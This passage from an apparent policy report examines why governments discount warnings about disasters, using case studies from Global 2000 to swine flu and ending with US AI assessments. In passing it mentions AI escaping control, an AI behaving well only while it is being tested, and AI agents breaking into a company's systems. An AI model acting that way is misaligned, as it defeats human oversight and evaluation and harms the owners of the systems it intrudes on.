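Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single later election cycle, and that its savings over all future years were worth about $15, after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. By their rough calculation, adding $1 per person to preparedness before the 2000 election would have cost $291 million and left the public about $4 billion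 better off. The $4 billion figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the extra projects would work as well as the average one, and governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

Presidents seem to respond to these incentives. A county received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote that the president's party had won there at the previous election. Preparedness spending did not vary with the vote in this way.

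Healy and Malhotra found little support for the idea that voters ignore preparedness because its benefits arrive after the president who paid for it has left office. Voters gave no credit even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and large projects earned no more credit than small ones. Who received the money mattered more, as voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward prevention that paid them personally.

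Election results don't reveal what people want, however. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. When asked to choose, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. The survey also described imaginary governors who were seeking re-election and had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor about 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, also found that people strongly preferred prevention.

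People may be more generous in a survey than in a voting booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. Only 11 were on disaster preparedness, and some of those took place soon after a disaster, when support would have been unusually high.

The two studies can both be right if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told every respondent what the governor had done, but real voters may never learn that the government has strengthened a flood wall. Successful prevention also leaves nothing to see, as Grabo noted about warnings of war in *Warning Intelligence*. Successes may go unnoticed even within government, because officials can rarely prove that a good forecast averted a disaster.

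Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed American state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to a summary of the research, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, and legislators are more willing to fund it. Evidence about public opinion could correct that mistake, but it would not make prevention more visible.

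Prevention can win votes when people see it or have just been frightened. Healy and Malhotra point to airport security after the attacks of September 2001, because passengers encounter it whenever they fly. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of voters in California approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Experts had been warning about the state's levees since before the hurricane. The effect may not last long. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as the top concern. The questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

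### Whose job is it?

In his foreword to a study of the 1941 Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that governments are surprised by dangers "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of", as well as by those nobody has thought of. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces the passage.

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, found signs of this in interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. The interviewees included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and staff of charities and companies. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020 and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them, and what kept governments from handling them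 better.

Interviewees were widely sceptical of existing arrangements. One, who had written AI policy, did not know how governments would respond to a big international crisis involving AI. Several expected governments to act only after a disaster. A senior adviser said in late 2019, shortly before Covid-19 spread around the world, that governments would probably do the same with pandemics.

Some obstacles were deeply rooted, such as elections, yearly budgets and rivalry between countries. But Nathan and Hyams concluded that catastrophic risk is often neglected almost by accident, because overstretched politicians and officials let it fall "between the cracks". One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Another said that when a health ministry asks a finance ministry for money for "preparedness", finance officials want to know what return they will get, but the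 two ministries have no agreed definition of the word.

Accidental neglect should be easier to correct than opposition. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide in Congress to change a few words in a directive, which led to significant spending on research into the ethics of a catastrophic risk, even though the aide's boss, a member of Congress, did not much care about the subject.

Nathan and Hyams found their 16 interviewees through trusted contacts and personal recommendations, and they don't claim that the group represents all policymakers. They also did not test whether governments do more about a risk that has a clear owner. Britain had a lead department for pandemics before Covid-19 and was still poorly prepared, so ownership alone is not enough.

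In some recent British cases, it has been unclear which department is responsible for a risk or its assessment. No department would take responsibility for the assessment of collapsing ecosystems, and the AI chapter of the *Chronic Risks Analysis* names no lead department. DSIT keeps the AI Risk Register, but if an AI system disabled the power grid, the energy department, the Cabinet Office and the security services would all have to act.

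Individual officials have little reason to plan for the long term. *Futures Ecosystems and Nudges for Futures Literacy* (Heng, 2023) quotes a futures team at the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which wrote that "thinking about the future is rarely incentivized". Officials get noticed for handling this week's crisis well, but have little to show for spending two years preparing for something that doesn't happen.

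Some officials also find the subject embarrassing. When Heng raised AI and existential risk with a group of civil servants, one asked if he meant "something like those Terminator movies". This is one anecdote, but one of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees similarly thought that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders and sounded "too far out", and suggested using a duller phrase from ordinary risk management.

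### Too many warnings

Schelling wrote his foreword for *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND. American intelligence had collected many clues to the attack, but, as RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) puts it, the country missed the signals amid the noise. A signal is evidence that points to the real danger, and noise is evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. In 1941 there were also reasons to expect Japan to attack South East Asia or the Soviet Union. The clues that mattered were easy to identify after the attack, but nobody had separated them from the rest beforehand.

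A British minister today faces a similar problem. The National Risk Register has 95 entries and the *Chronic Risks Analysis* adds 26 more, and ministers also receive warnings from think tanks, companies and foreign governments. Even good analysts will raise many false alarms if most of the risks they assess never happen.

Suppose a department receives 100 warnings, five of them about disasters that will occur. Its analysts mark four of those five as serious, but they also mark 19 of the other 95. The minister receives 23 warnings marked serious, of which four, or 17%, are right. With a stricter standard, the analysts would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real disasters.

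A minister who has seen 19 of 23 serious warnings come to nothing may well stop listening. The American political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that the biggest intelligence failures came mainly from leaders, who often dismissed correct estimates, rather than from analysts who had missed the evidence. Wohlstetter had already argued that the problem of warning can't be separated from the problem of deciding what to do.

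Betts was pessimistic about the usual remedies. Leaders don't have time for some of them, and others create new problems. If analysts always present the worst case, for example, leaders will learn to ignore it. If a government appoints someone to argue against the official view in every discussion, that person can become a formality. He thought many causes of error were dilemmas with no clean solution, which is a reason not to assume that a better-written report would have been enough.

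A correct warning can also look like a false alarm. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because it has lost the advantage of surprise, nothing happens and the analysts seem to have been wrong. A warning about AI would seem wrong in the same way if it led developers to fix a dangerous fault before anyone was hurt.

Wohlstetter and Betts studied attacks by foreign enemies, who hide their plans and try to deceive. AI companies also keep secrets, but much of the evidence about AI is public, and governments can run their own tests on the systems. The difficulty with AI is usually that experts disagree about what the evidence means.

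### Growth and competition with China

A minister can believe a warning and still decide that something else matters more. For AI, the main priorities competing with safety are economic growth and staying ahead of other countries, above all China.

American officials have openly described AI as a race. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". That July, the White House published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*. A year after Vance's speech, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the AI summit in New Delhi that the administration rejected global governance of AI. Britain's government emphasised rivalry less, but in January 2025 it made AI a central part of its plans for growth.

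Politicians choose public arguments partly to please an audience, so their statements are imperfect evidence of why they make decisions. But Nathan and Hyams's interviewees described the same pressures in private several years earlier. The director of one charity said that regulating alone might just encourage companies to move to a country that didn't regulate.

A serious argument for this is that if America slows its AI companies down and China does not, the world may end up with the same dangerous systems a little later, built by a government that Americans trust less. Each country could then prefer to race even if both would be safer going slowly. The argument became stronger as America's lead narrowed, because a country with a smaller lead can't pause for as long without being overtaken.

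However, the argument applies only to measures that slow development or put companies at a disadvantage. It does not explain why a government would fail to plan for an AI-driven power cut, decide which minister would take charge, or hire people to test new models. None of these steps would help China, and some would protect the country's own companies from sabotage. A politician who uses competition to reject them probably has another reason.

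Rival goals can also affect whether leaders want to hear a warning. One of ODNI's complaints about the team behind the cancelled *Global Trends* was that its work served an agenda contrary to the president's priorities. Officials who object on such grounds fault an assessment for conflicting with existing policy, even though the policy might be mistaken.

### When is discounting reasonable?

Ministers have good reasons to be sceptical of official warnings about AI. Many of the claims are too vague to use, because a minister can't decide how much to spend when told only that something "could" happen. The experts behind such claims also have a mixed forecasting record.

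False alarms also do harm. In 1976, the US government vaccinated over 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. People who remember an episode like that may trust the next warning less, as some in Britain did after the 2009 swine flu. Acting too early on AI could lead to rules for the wrong technology or delay a medical discovery.

Money for AI safety also has other uses. A health minister who can save lives this year by hiring nurses would need a strong reason to spend the money on preventing a disaster that may never happen. People can also describe any number of such disasters, and a government that gave £100 million to every group that warned of a small chance of a huge one would soon run out of money.

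Finally, waiting has value when a government is likely to learn more. If a department will know in two years whether a danger is real, and the remedy takes six months, it can reasonably wait.

These are good reasons to demand better evidence, but not to ignore a warning. A minister who finds a claim too vague can ask the authors for a probability, a date and the reasons for both. Waiting makes sense only if the remedy is quick, and a treaty or a new field of safety research could take ten years.

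The argument from false alarms is weaker than it looks, because a precaution can be right even if the disaster never happens. Most people who insure their house never have a fire, and they don't think they were foolish to buy insurance. A precaution should be judged by whether its likely benefits outweighed its drawbacks, given what people knew at the time.

### What would a minister need to believe?

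A simple calculation shows how likely a disaster must be for a precaution to pay off. The figures are invented. Suppose a disaster would cost £10 billion, and a £100 million programme would halve the loss. The programme saves £5 billion if the disaster happens and nothing if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance of the disaster, the programme breaks even when

*p* × £5 billion = £100 million,

which gives a *p* of 2%. The programme is worth buying at any higher probability, even though the disaster will most likely never happen. The minister with 23 serious warnings, of which only 17% were right, should therefore act on all of them if each had similar costs and benefits.

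Now suppose that only a tenth of the benefit falls within the minister's term, and that the minister ignores the rest. To the minister, the £5 billion saving is then worth only £500 million, and the break-even probability rises to 20%. At a 10% chance of disaster, the programme would save the country an average of £500 million, five times its cost. The minister would count only £50 million of that, half the cost, and so would reject the programme.

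The figure of one tenth is only an illustration, and the share may be larger for natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra estimate that about half of the total benefit of preparedness came within one four-year cycle, though this was the cycle after the spending. If the minister counted half of the benefit, the threshold would be 4%.

Sound caution can also raise the threshold. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

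| Assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| The programme halves the loss, and all of the benefit counts | 2% |
| The programme cuts the loss by only a quarter | 4% |
| The disaster is 20 years away, and the Treasury discounts future benefits by 3.5% a year | 4% |
| The same money would bring £3 of benefit for every £1 if spent elsewhere | 6% |
| Only the tenth of the benefit that falls within the minister's term counts | 20% |

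Doubts about the programme, the distance of the disaster and better uses for the money are all legitimate reasons to reject a programme. If all three applied, the threshold would be about 24%, higher than if the minister considered only the current term. So if a minister rejects a programme at a 10% risk, an outsider cannot tell from that alone whether the minister was careful or short-sighted.

A minister who was certain to stay in office for thirty years would still worry about whether a programme worked and what else the money could buy, but would have no reason to ignore benefits that arrived after five years. The entire rise from 2% to 20% in the example therefore comes from incentives, because the country gets the later nine-tenths of the benefit whoever is in power.

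The calculation also leaves out considerations that would lower the threshold. It treats a £10 billion loss as a hundred times as bad as a £100 million one, but a country can absorb small losses more easily than large ones, and it can't recover from some disasters. The loss from an existential risk is so hard to price that the result would depend mostly on the price chosen. The method is more useful for limited dangers, such as an AI-enabled attack on a power network.

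### What if the danger arrives within one term?

Short-termism is a less convincing explanation for why ministers discount AI risk assessments if the danger is close. In Take-Off, the British scenario in which AI escapes control, AI systems overtake human experts in 2029, when the current Parliament could still be sitting. Ministers who thought this likely would have a selfish reason to act, because they might see most of a precaution's benefit during their own term. In the worked example, the threshold would fall from 20% back towards 2%.

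Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters would not reward preparedness even if its benefits came sooner. The voters they studied gave presidents no credit for it even when a project started and finished within one term. Much AI safety work is also less visible than a flood wall. If a minister paid for tests that stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model, few voters would know.

Fear of blame might be a stronger motive than hope of reward. For ordinary natural disasters, Healy and Malhotra could not detect a loss of votes from the damage itself. But the press heavily covered the government's slow response to Hurricane Katrina, and the Republicans lost badly in 2006 and 2008 despite more than $94.8 billion in federal aid. A major AI disaster would probably get at least as much coverage, but fear of blame can't influence a minister who doesn't expect the disaster.

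Unclear ownership of a risk becomes more harmful as the danger gets closer, because departments have less time to agree on who is in charge. In Britain, part of the problem with AI is that DSIT, the apparent owner, keeps the AI Risk Register and is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. Giving it sole charge of AI risk would settle who was responsible, but the same ministers would still have to weigh safety against growth.

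The number of warnings about AI makes them difficult to use, since experts' dates for AGI have ranged from 2025 to never. Shorter-range forecasts should help, because a minister can check a forecast for next year, unlike one for 2055, and then give more weight to the people who got it right. This only works if forecasters give dates and probabilities, which official reports on AI seldom do.

Competition is probably the explanation that fits AI best. A minister who builds flood defences gives up only money, because nobody profits from a flood. But the AI systems that might cause a disaster are the same ones that ministers hope will bring growth and military strength. If very powerful AI is only three years away, so are those benefits, and a government that believes the warning may decide to develop AI faster.

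## What happened to earlier official warnings outside AI?

It is too early to judge the most serious official warnings about AI, but enough time has passed to judge the five older warnings about other dangers covered here. The Reagan administration ignored most of a report on the global environment. Congress took up a commission's plan for homeland security only after the attacks of September 2001. British officials began to act on a warning about pandemics but did not finish. Governments acted in time to limit damage to the ozone layer. The United States also acted early against a flu epidemic, which never came.

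Not all of these warnings were long-range. The flu warning looked less than a year ahead, and the British exercise tested whether the country was ready at the time.

### The Global 2000 Report

In May 1977, President Jimmy Carter asked the State Department and the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, for a one-year study of how population, resources and the environment would probably change by 2000. According to Resources' *Entering the Twenty-First Century*, the study took more than three years. Carter received it in July 1980, less than four months before he lost the election.

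Thirteen agencies contributed to the study, from the Department of Agriculture to the CIA. Time wrote in *A presidential panel finds the global outlook extremely bleak* that the study differed from earlier gloomy forecasts because the US government now backed their message. The study team said its projections showed what was likely if policies and the pace of technological progress did not change. It warned that they were not predictions, and The Christian Science Monitor repeated the warning in *Stresses loom*.

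Carter had ordered a plan of action as well as a description of the problems. The Global 2000 Report contained no recommendations, and officials put those in a second report, *Global Future: Time to Act* (Yost, 1981). It came out in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan took office. If the first study had taken one year as planned, Carter would have had more than two years to act on it.

Reagan's administration cut the council's staff sharply. Regenstein writes in *The Global 2000 Report* that Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, largely ignored the recommendations. Yet Moore (1985) complained in *Half-Truths and Consequences*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the report was still influencing public policy after four years of Reagan. Both could be right, since officials can keep using a report the president dislikes. But Moore wanted his readers to oppose the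 report, which gave him a reason to exaggerate its influence.

The Global 2000 Report's projections had mixed success, so judgments of its accuracy depend on which ones are checked. EBSCO's *The Global 2000 Report Is Issued* gives the population forecast for 2000 as 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, an error of around 4%. The study team also expected food prices to double after inflation, but they fell. Forty years after the report, The Daily Climate's *A global I-told-you-so* called it "startlingly accurate", citing air pollution in India and China.

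The report does badly on the tests of influence. It's hard to name a major Reagan administration decision that followed the report's proposals, let alone one that would not have happened without them.

### The Hart-Rudman Commission

Defense Secretary William Cohen set up the US Commission on National Security/21st Century in 1998, led by two former senators, the Democrat Gary Hart and the Republican Warren Rudman. The commission's first report, *New World Coming* (1999), covered the first quarter of the new century. Its best-known line, quoted at the time in an Air & Space Forces Magazine piece also titled *New World Coming*, was that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers". Three weeks after the report was published, the House Armed Services Committee held a hearing with both chairmen, recorded in *The Phase One Report of the United States Commission on National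 Security* (1999).

The commission's final report came out in late January 2001, as George W. Bush took office. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hart-Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense*, the commission thought a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years and found that the government had no coherent structures to deal with one. It proposed a National Homeland Security Agency to combine the federal disaster agency with the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol.

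In March, a congressman introduced a bill to create the agency, but Congress did not pass it. In May, Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a separate review. On 11 September, terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people. Bush first set up a small White House office, and in November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which took in all four bodies the commission had named.

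The law closely matches the commission's proposal, and the administration had not planned such a department before the attacks, but the attacks were plainly the main cause of its creation. The commission's most likely contribution was to have a design ready when the attacks made reform politically possible. Even that is uncertain, because Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* lists several similar reports, including one from December 2000 that called for an emergency planning council inside the disaster agency.

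Faster action in 2001 would probably not have prevented the attacks. The commission did not foresee the method or the date, and Congress could hardly have built a working agency in under eight months. The commission's 1999 report left two years to act, but it described the danger without proposing the agency. Ministers and legislators also have little reason to hurry when they read that an attack is likely at some point in 25 years.

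The commission was right about the danger, but according to a critique in the library of the US Office of Justice Programs, it read social science very selectively, particularly to support the idea that globalisation would make parts of the Third World reject western culture.

### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, health services, local emergency groups and prisons spent three days rehearsing a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. In the scenario, up to half the population caught the disease and between 200,000 and 400,000 people died. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes what officials did with the results.

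The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that Britain's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. In February 2017, Theresa May, then prime minister, and other ministers discussed pandemic flu in a committee, but nobody mentioned that conclusion. The committee set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work and then never met again. The board was supposed to finish in early 2018, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

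By June 2020, with Covid-19 already spreading, officials had completed only eight of the 22 lessons. Scotland had completed 14. The finished work in England included a draft emergency bill and some plans for managing large numbers of deaths. The unfinished work included plans to expand hospital and social care capacity.

The immediate reason was a shortage of staff. From late 2018, the Cabinet Office moved people to Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer helped in some ways, because the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff, built up medicine stocks and learned more about supply chains. But the board had already missed its deadline, and Hallett concluded that it would have been late even without Yellowhammer. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said the board's existence had reassured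 him, which shows that a committee can make ministers less worried about a danger without making anyone safer.

Completing all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap, because Cygnus tested only flu and did not cover how to stop the disease from spreading. The government's 2019 risk assessment also focused too heavily on flu. Its worst case was 820,000 deaths for flu but 200 for any other new infectious disease, because officials based the second scenario on the limited outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, in 2002 and 2003. Covid-19, also caused by a coronavirus, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

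Hallett found four other flaws in how officials assessed risk. They planned to cope with illness instead of preventing it. They gave too little thought to how one disruption, or the response to it, would cause others. They overlooked people who were vulnerable because of poverty or bad health. They also failed to connect the assessment to the equipment and skills the country would need, such as mass testing.

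Officials had come closer to the right questions in February 2016, in a smaller exercise called Alice about MERS, a deadly coronavirus that had reached South Korea the year before. Alice produced 12 actions, including a plan to increase testing and a study of quarantine, but the health department never assigned them to anyone. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn of the exercise until 2022. Its chief executive said knowing about the quarantine question would have changed local plans.

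Hallett rejected some witnesses' claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan" that nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and MERS had shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, had a better defence. She said that the government couldn't plan for everything, that her team lacked the capacity for many pandemic scenarios, and that the system relied on adapting general capabilities quickly. That approach is sensible when the capabilities exist, but the government had to build those for mass testing and contact tracing during the emergency.

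Hallett also wants planners to give less weight to likelihood, although doing so would make it harder for governments to decide how much to spend on each danger.

Cygnus meets the tests of influence surprisingly well. Ministers set up the board in response to the exercise, the board's work followed many of the exercise's lessons, and there is no sign that they had planned it beforehand. So an assessment can change a decision and still leave a country badly prepared if nobody checks that the work gets done. Hallett recommended that governments publish an action plan within six months of every exercise, saying who will do what. The British governments had responded to her report by January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and the UK government published a wider resilience plan that July.

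### The ozone layer

The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974, chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying it. The WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, issued a first scientific statement in 1975, and an international meeting of experts drew up a plan of action in 1977. The WMO and the UN Environment Programme then organised a series of assessments by hundreds of scientists.

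For ten years, governments did fairly little. Some restricted CFCs in spray cans, but Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues note that total emissions of ozone-depleting substances were still rising substantially before 1987. Scientific findings and diplomatic agreements then followed one another closely, according to a chronology by NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere. A three-volume assessment came out in 1985, the year governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they agreed to cooperate but not to make any cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

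Industry's position changed in the meantime. American manufacturers had resisted controls for years, but in 1986 the largest, DuPont, backed international limits. It expected it could sell replacements, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too.

The WMO states that the assessments it organised provided the basis for the negotiations, but it is not a neutral judge of their influence. The Antarctic ozone hole also put pressure on governments, even though scientists had not yet established its cause when governments signed the treaty. There is better evidence of influence after 1987. The treaty requires governments to review its controls at least every four years in the light of expert assessments, and they later replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. StrategicRISK's *The success of the 1987 Montreal Protocol* explains that one of the three expert panels covers the technology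 and economics of replacing CFCs. Negotiators therefore learned which bans were practical and affordable, as well as which substances were dangerous.

The main ozone-depleting substances are now declining, according to AAAS's *The Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion and Its Impacts on Environmental Policy*. Some of their replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to control those too.

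### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976, a flu virus related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One died, 12 others fell ill, and up to 500 may have caught it without serious illness. Doctors searched worldwide for the virus and found no other outbreak.

The next health secretary asked Neustadt and Fineberg to reconstruct what followed, which they did in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). On 10 March, a panel of experts advised the government to make a vaccine. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20%, but nobody stated a figure at the meeting. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), then wrote a memo in which he described "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and asked for a decision within two weeks. On 15 March, after meeting Sencer, the health secretary,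 David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

In five days, a danger that most of the experts thought unlikely had become a certainty in an official note. No journalist was involved.

President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. He had consulted leading scientists that afternoon and invited objections, but none raised any. His advisers felt trapped, because they expected Sencer's memo to leak if Ford rejected it. Mathews said later that no politician could face voters after a pandemic and explain that the chance had seemed too low to bother with. Fear of blame can evidently push ministers towards prevention, at least when the danger is months away and a memo names them.

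Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government responsible for claims. It acted partly because an unidentified disease in Pennsylvania, later named Legionnaires' disease, had briefly looked as though it might be swine flu. Vaccination started in October. Officials suspended it on 16 December, after some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and occasionally death. The feared pandemic never came, and later research put the extra risk of the syndrome at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

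This is the clearest case of influence among the five. Ford's decision matched the memo's recommendation, came 11 days after the memo, and was not based on any earlier plan.

Making the vaccine seems to have been reasonable, even though a pandemic was unlikely. To use invented percentages, suppose there was a 1% chance of a pandemic as deadly as that of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. That is 5,000 deaths on average. If vaccination would have prevented half of them, the $135 million would have saved 2,500 lives at $54,000 each, which is good value.

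The weaker decision was to commit in March to injecting everyone in the autumn. One panel member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead, and the panel did not answer. Sencer's staff had a serious argument against waiting. Immunity takes about two weeks to develop, and air travel could spread flu across the country faster than that. But officials had time to review the evidence between March and October, and by August no new case had appeared anywhere for six months. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that officials write down at the start what evidence would make them change course and what they would do then.

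### What made the difference?

| Case | Cost of acting | Substitute or remedy | Visible trigger | Named owner | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global 2000 | Very high, across much of the economy | Partial | No single event | None for the whole problem | Many sectors stood to lose |
| Hart-Rudman | Moderate, mainly reorganisation | A ready design for an agency | The attacks themselves | None before 2001 | Little at stake in the reorganisation |
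| UK pandemic planning | Modest next to the damage | Known methods such as testing, but little capacity | None until January 2020 | Health department, with the Cabinet Office | No significant opposition |
| Ozone | Moderate, in a few products | Replacements for CFCs | Antarctic hole, 1985 | Two UN agencies, then a treaty body | Opposed, then partly in favour |
| Swine flu | $135 million, plus side effects | A vaccine | Fort Dix | CDC | Manufacturers willing, insurers not |

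A visible trigger is the clearest difference between the cases where governments acted and those where they didn't. But the 2001 attacks came too late for governments to prevent the harm, and the swine flu outbreak at Fort Dix was misleading. Only the Antarctic ozone hole pointed to a real danger while there was still time to avoid most of the harm.

Putting someone in charge of a risk made less difference than one might expect. Two departments were responsible for pandemic planning and had a list of cheap measures to take, but officials still left most of them undone. In the swine flu case, Sencer, the official responsible, may have been too keen to act. He had a vaccine to offer and a staff committed to preventing disease, and he wrote his memo so that ministers would find it hard to refuse.

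The ozone warnings had nearly every advantage at once, and five cases are too few to tell which ones mattered. Without replacements for CFCs, for example, DuPont might have kept fighting controls however good the science was.

### The warnings nobody remembers

People remember an ignored warning mainly when disaster follows. If the September 11 attacks had failed, few people would have heard of the Hart-Rudman Commission, and without Covid-19, no public inquiry would have examined Exercise Cygnus.

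Suppose governments ignore 200 serious warnings and ten come true. Inquiries and historians will study those ten and rarely look at the other 190. Someone who read only those studies would conclude that ignored warnings are usually right, when 95% were wrong. Successful prevention distorts the record in the opposite direction, because a warning can look like a false alarm when people acted on it and prevented the harm. The ozone warnings are unusual because scientists can measure the chemicals and calculate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol.

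The same thing happens within a single report. People quote the Hart-Rudman line about deaths on American soil and forget the commission's other forecasts. Annenberg's researchers called the commission's final report arguably the most prophetic of several, but they made that judgment after the attacks.

These five cases can't show how often a warning deserves action, because they are famous, not randomly chosen. A fairer study would start with a complete list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every entry in an old National Risk Register, and check whether about one in twenty of the risks that officials rated at 5% happened.

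### Which lessons apply to AI?

The swine flu case strengthens the argument for putting probabilities in AI assessments. Experts who privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% and experts who put it at 20% all agreed that one was possible, so Mathews could not tell their estimates apart.

Britain made the mistake of planning for a huge flu pandemic and a tiny outbreak of anything else. Officials could similarly prepare for the wrong AI emergency if they plan for AI-assisted cyber attacks and bioweapons but not for a loss of control. Staff shortages would also be a problem in an AI crisis, because the Cabinet Office would have to handle it alongside whatever else was happening.

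Governments could also split their decisions about AI, as Alexander wanted to split the vaccine decision, by preparing early and delaying the most expensive or restrictive measures until agreed evidence appeared. Sencer's staff objected that the danger might spread faster than the response, and this objection would be much more serious if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly.

The ozone case is a weaker guide to AI because CFC makers could sell the same customers a substitute. A refrigerator that uses a different gas still keeps food cold. Developers of the most capable AI have no such substitute, because the capability that might be dangerous is also what their customers pay for. Narrower systems could meet some needs, but not those of a company or an army that wants the best general system available.

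AI also lacks the past cases and reliable measurements that helped experts assess the other dangers. Flu pandemics in 1918, 1957 and 1968 gave experts a rough idea of how often to expect one, and scientists could measure ozone with instruments they trusted. There is no past AI catastrophe from which to calculate a rate, and experts disagree about how to measure what an AI system can do.

AI may also be less likely to produce a visible trigger for action. Scientists could detect the Antarctic ozone hole by measuring it, but an AI system that could recognise a test might behave well until the test was over, and a company that found a problem might keep it secret. A government that waits for a similar warning about AI assumes that the problem will be visible.

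## What did the United States do with its AI assessments?

Congress enacted parts of a major assessment by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, mostly those meant to help the country compete. Two later assessments dealt more directly with catastrophe, but neither is known to have led to a federal law or programme. The White House did reach a safety agreement with AI companies in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems.

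### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the commission in 2018. According to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), the commission's 15 members came from government, universities and industry, and included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle. In their final report, in March 2021, they urged the armed forces to make AI part of regular operations and the government to train more specialists and work with allies. They also supported fully autonomous weapons, provided that commanders authorised their use and followed international law.

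The commission supplied draft legislation, so members of Congress could introduce its proposals without writing the bills themselves. Its staff also kept working after publication, and Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* describes their plan to get specific proposals into the next defence act. Congress passes a defence act every year, so a proposal attached to one doesn't need its own bill.

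Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, told The Batch that lawmakers had put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the 2021 defence act. This is the best available count of results, though she had an obvious interest in a high number. The act became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report, so the 19 recommendations must have come from the commission's earlier advice and are not evidence of what the final report achieved.

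The Batch also repeats Wired's claim that the commission's recommendations had entered "over 190 laws" in 2021. That cannot be right as written, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year. The figure may refer to individual provisions or proposals.

Most of Rigler's examples were measures to help the United States compete. They included testing recruits for computational thinking, paying for civilian AI research and training personnel departments to develop AI talent. Some of the research money might have gone to safety, but none of these measures was mainly a precaution against disaster.

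Rigler's clearest example of risk reduction was the State Department's new cyberspace bureau, whose tasks included making an AI-driven conflict less likely and ensuring that America would win one if it happened. She said the department created the bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But the department had told Congress in June 2019, before the commission made its first recommendations, that it intended to create such a bureau, so the commission may have sped up the decision but did not prompt it.

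The commission also recommended that the government affirm that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from Russia and China. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of that decision. Their agreement closely matches the advice, but the commission had described human control as existing American policy, and many others also wanted China to agree.

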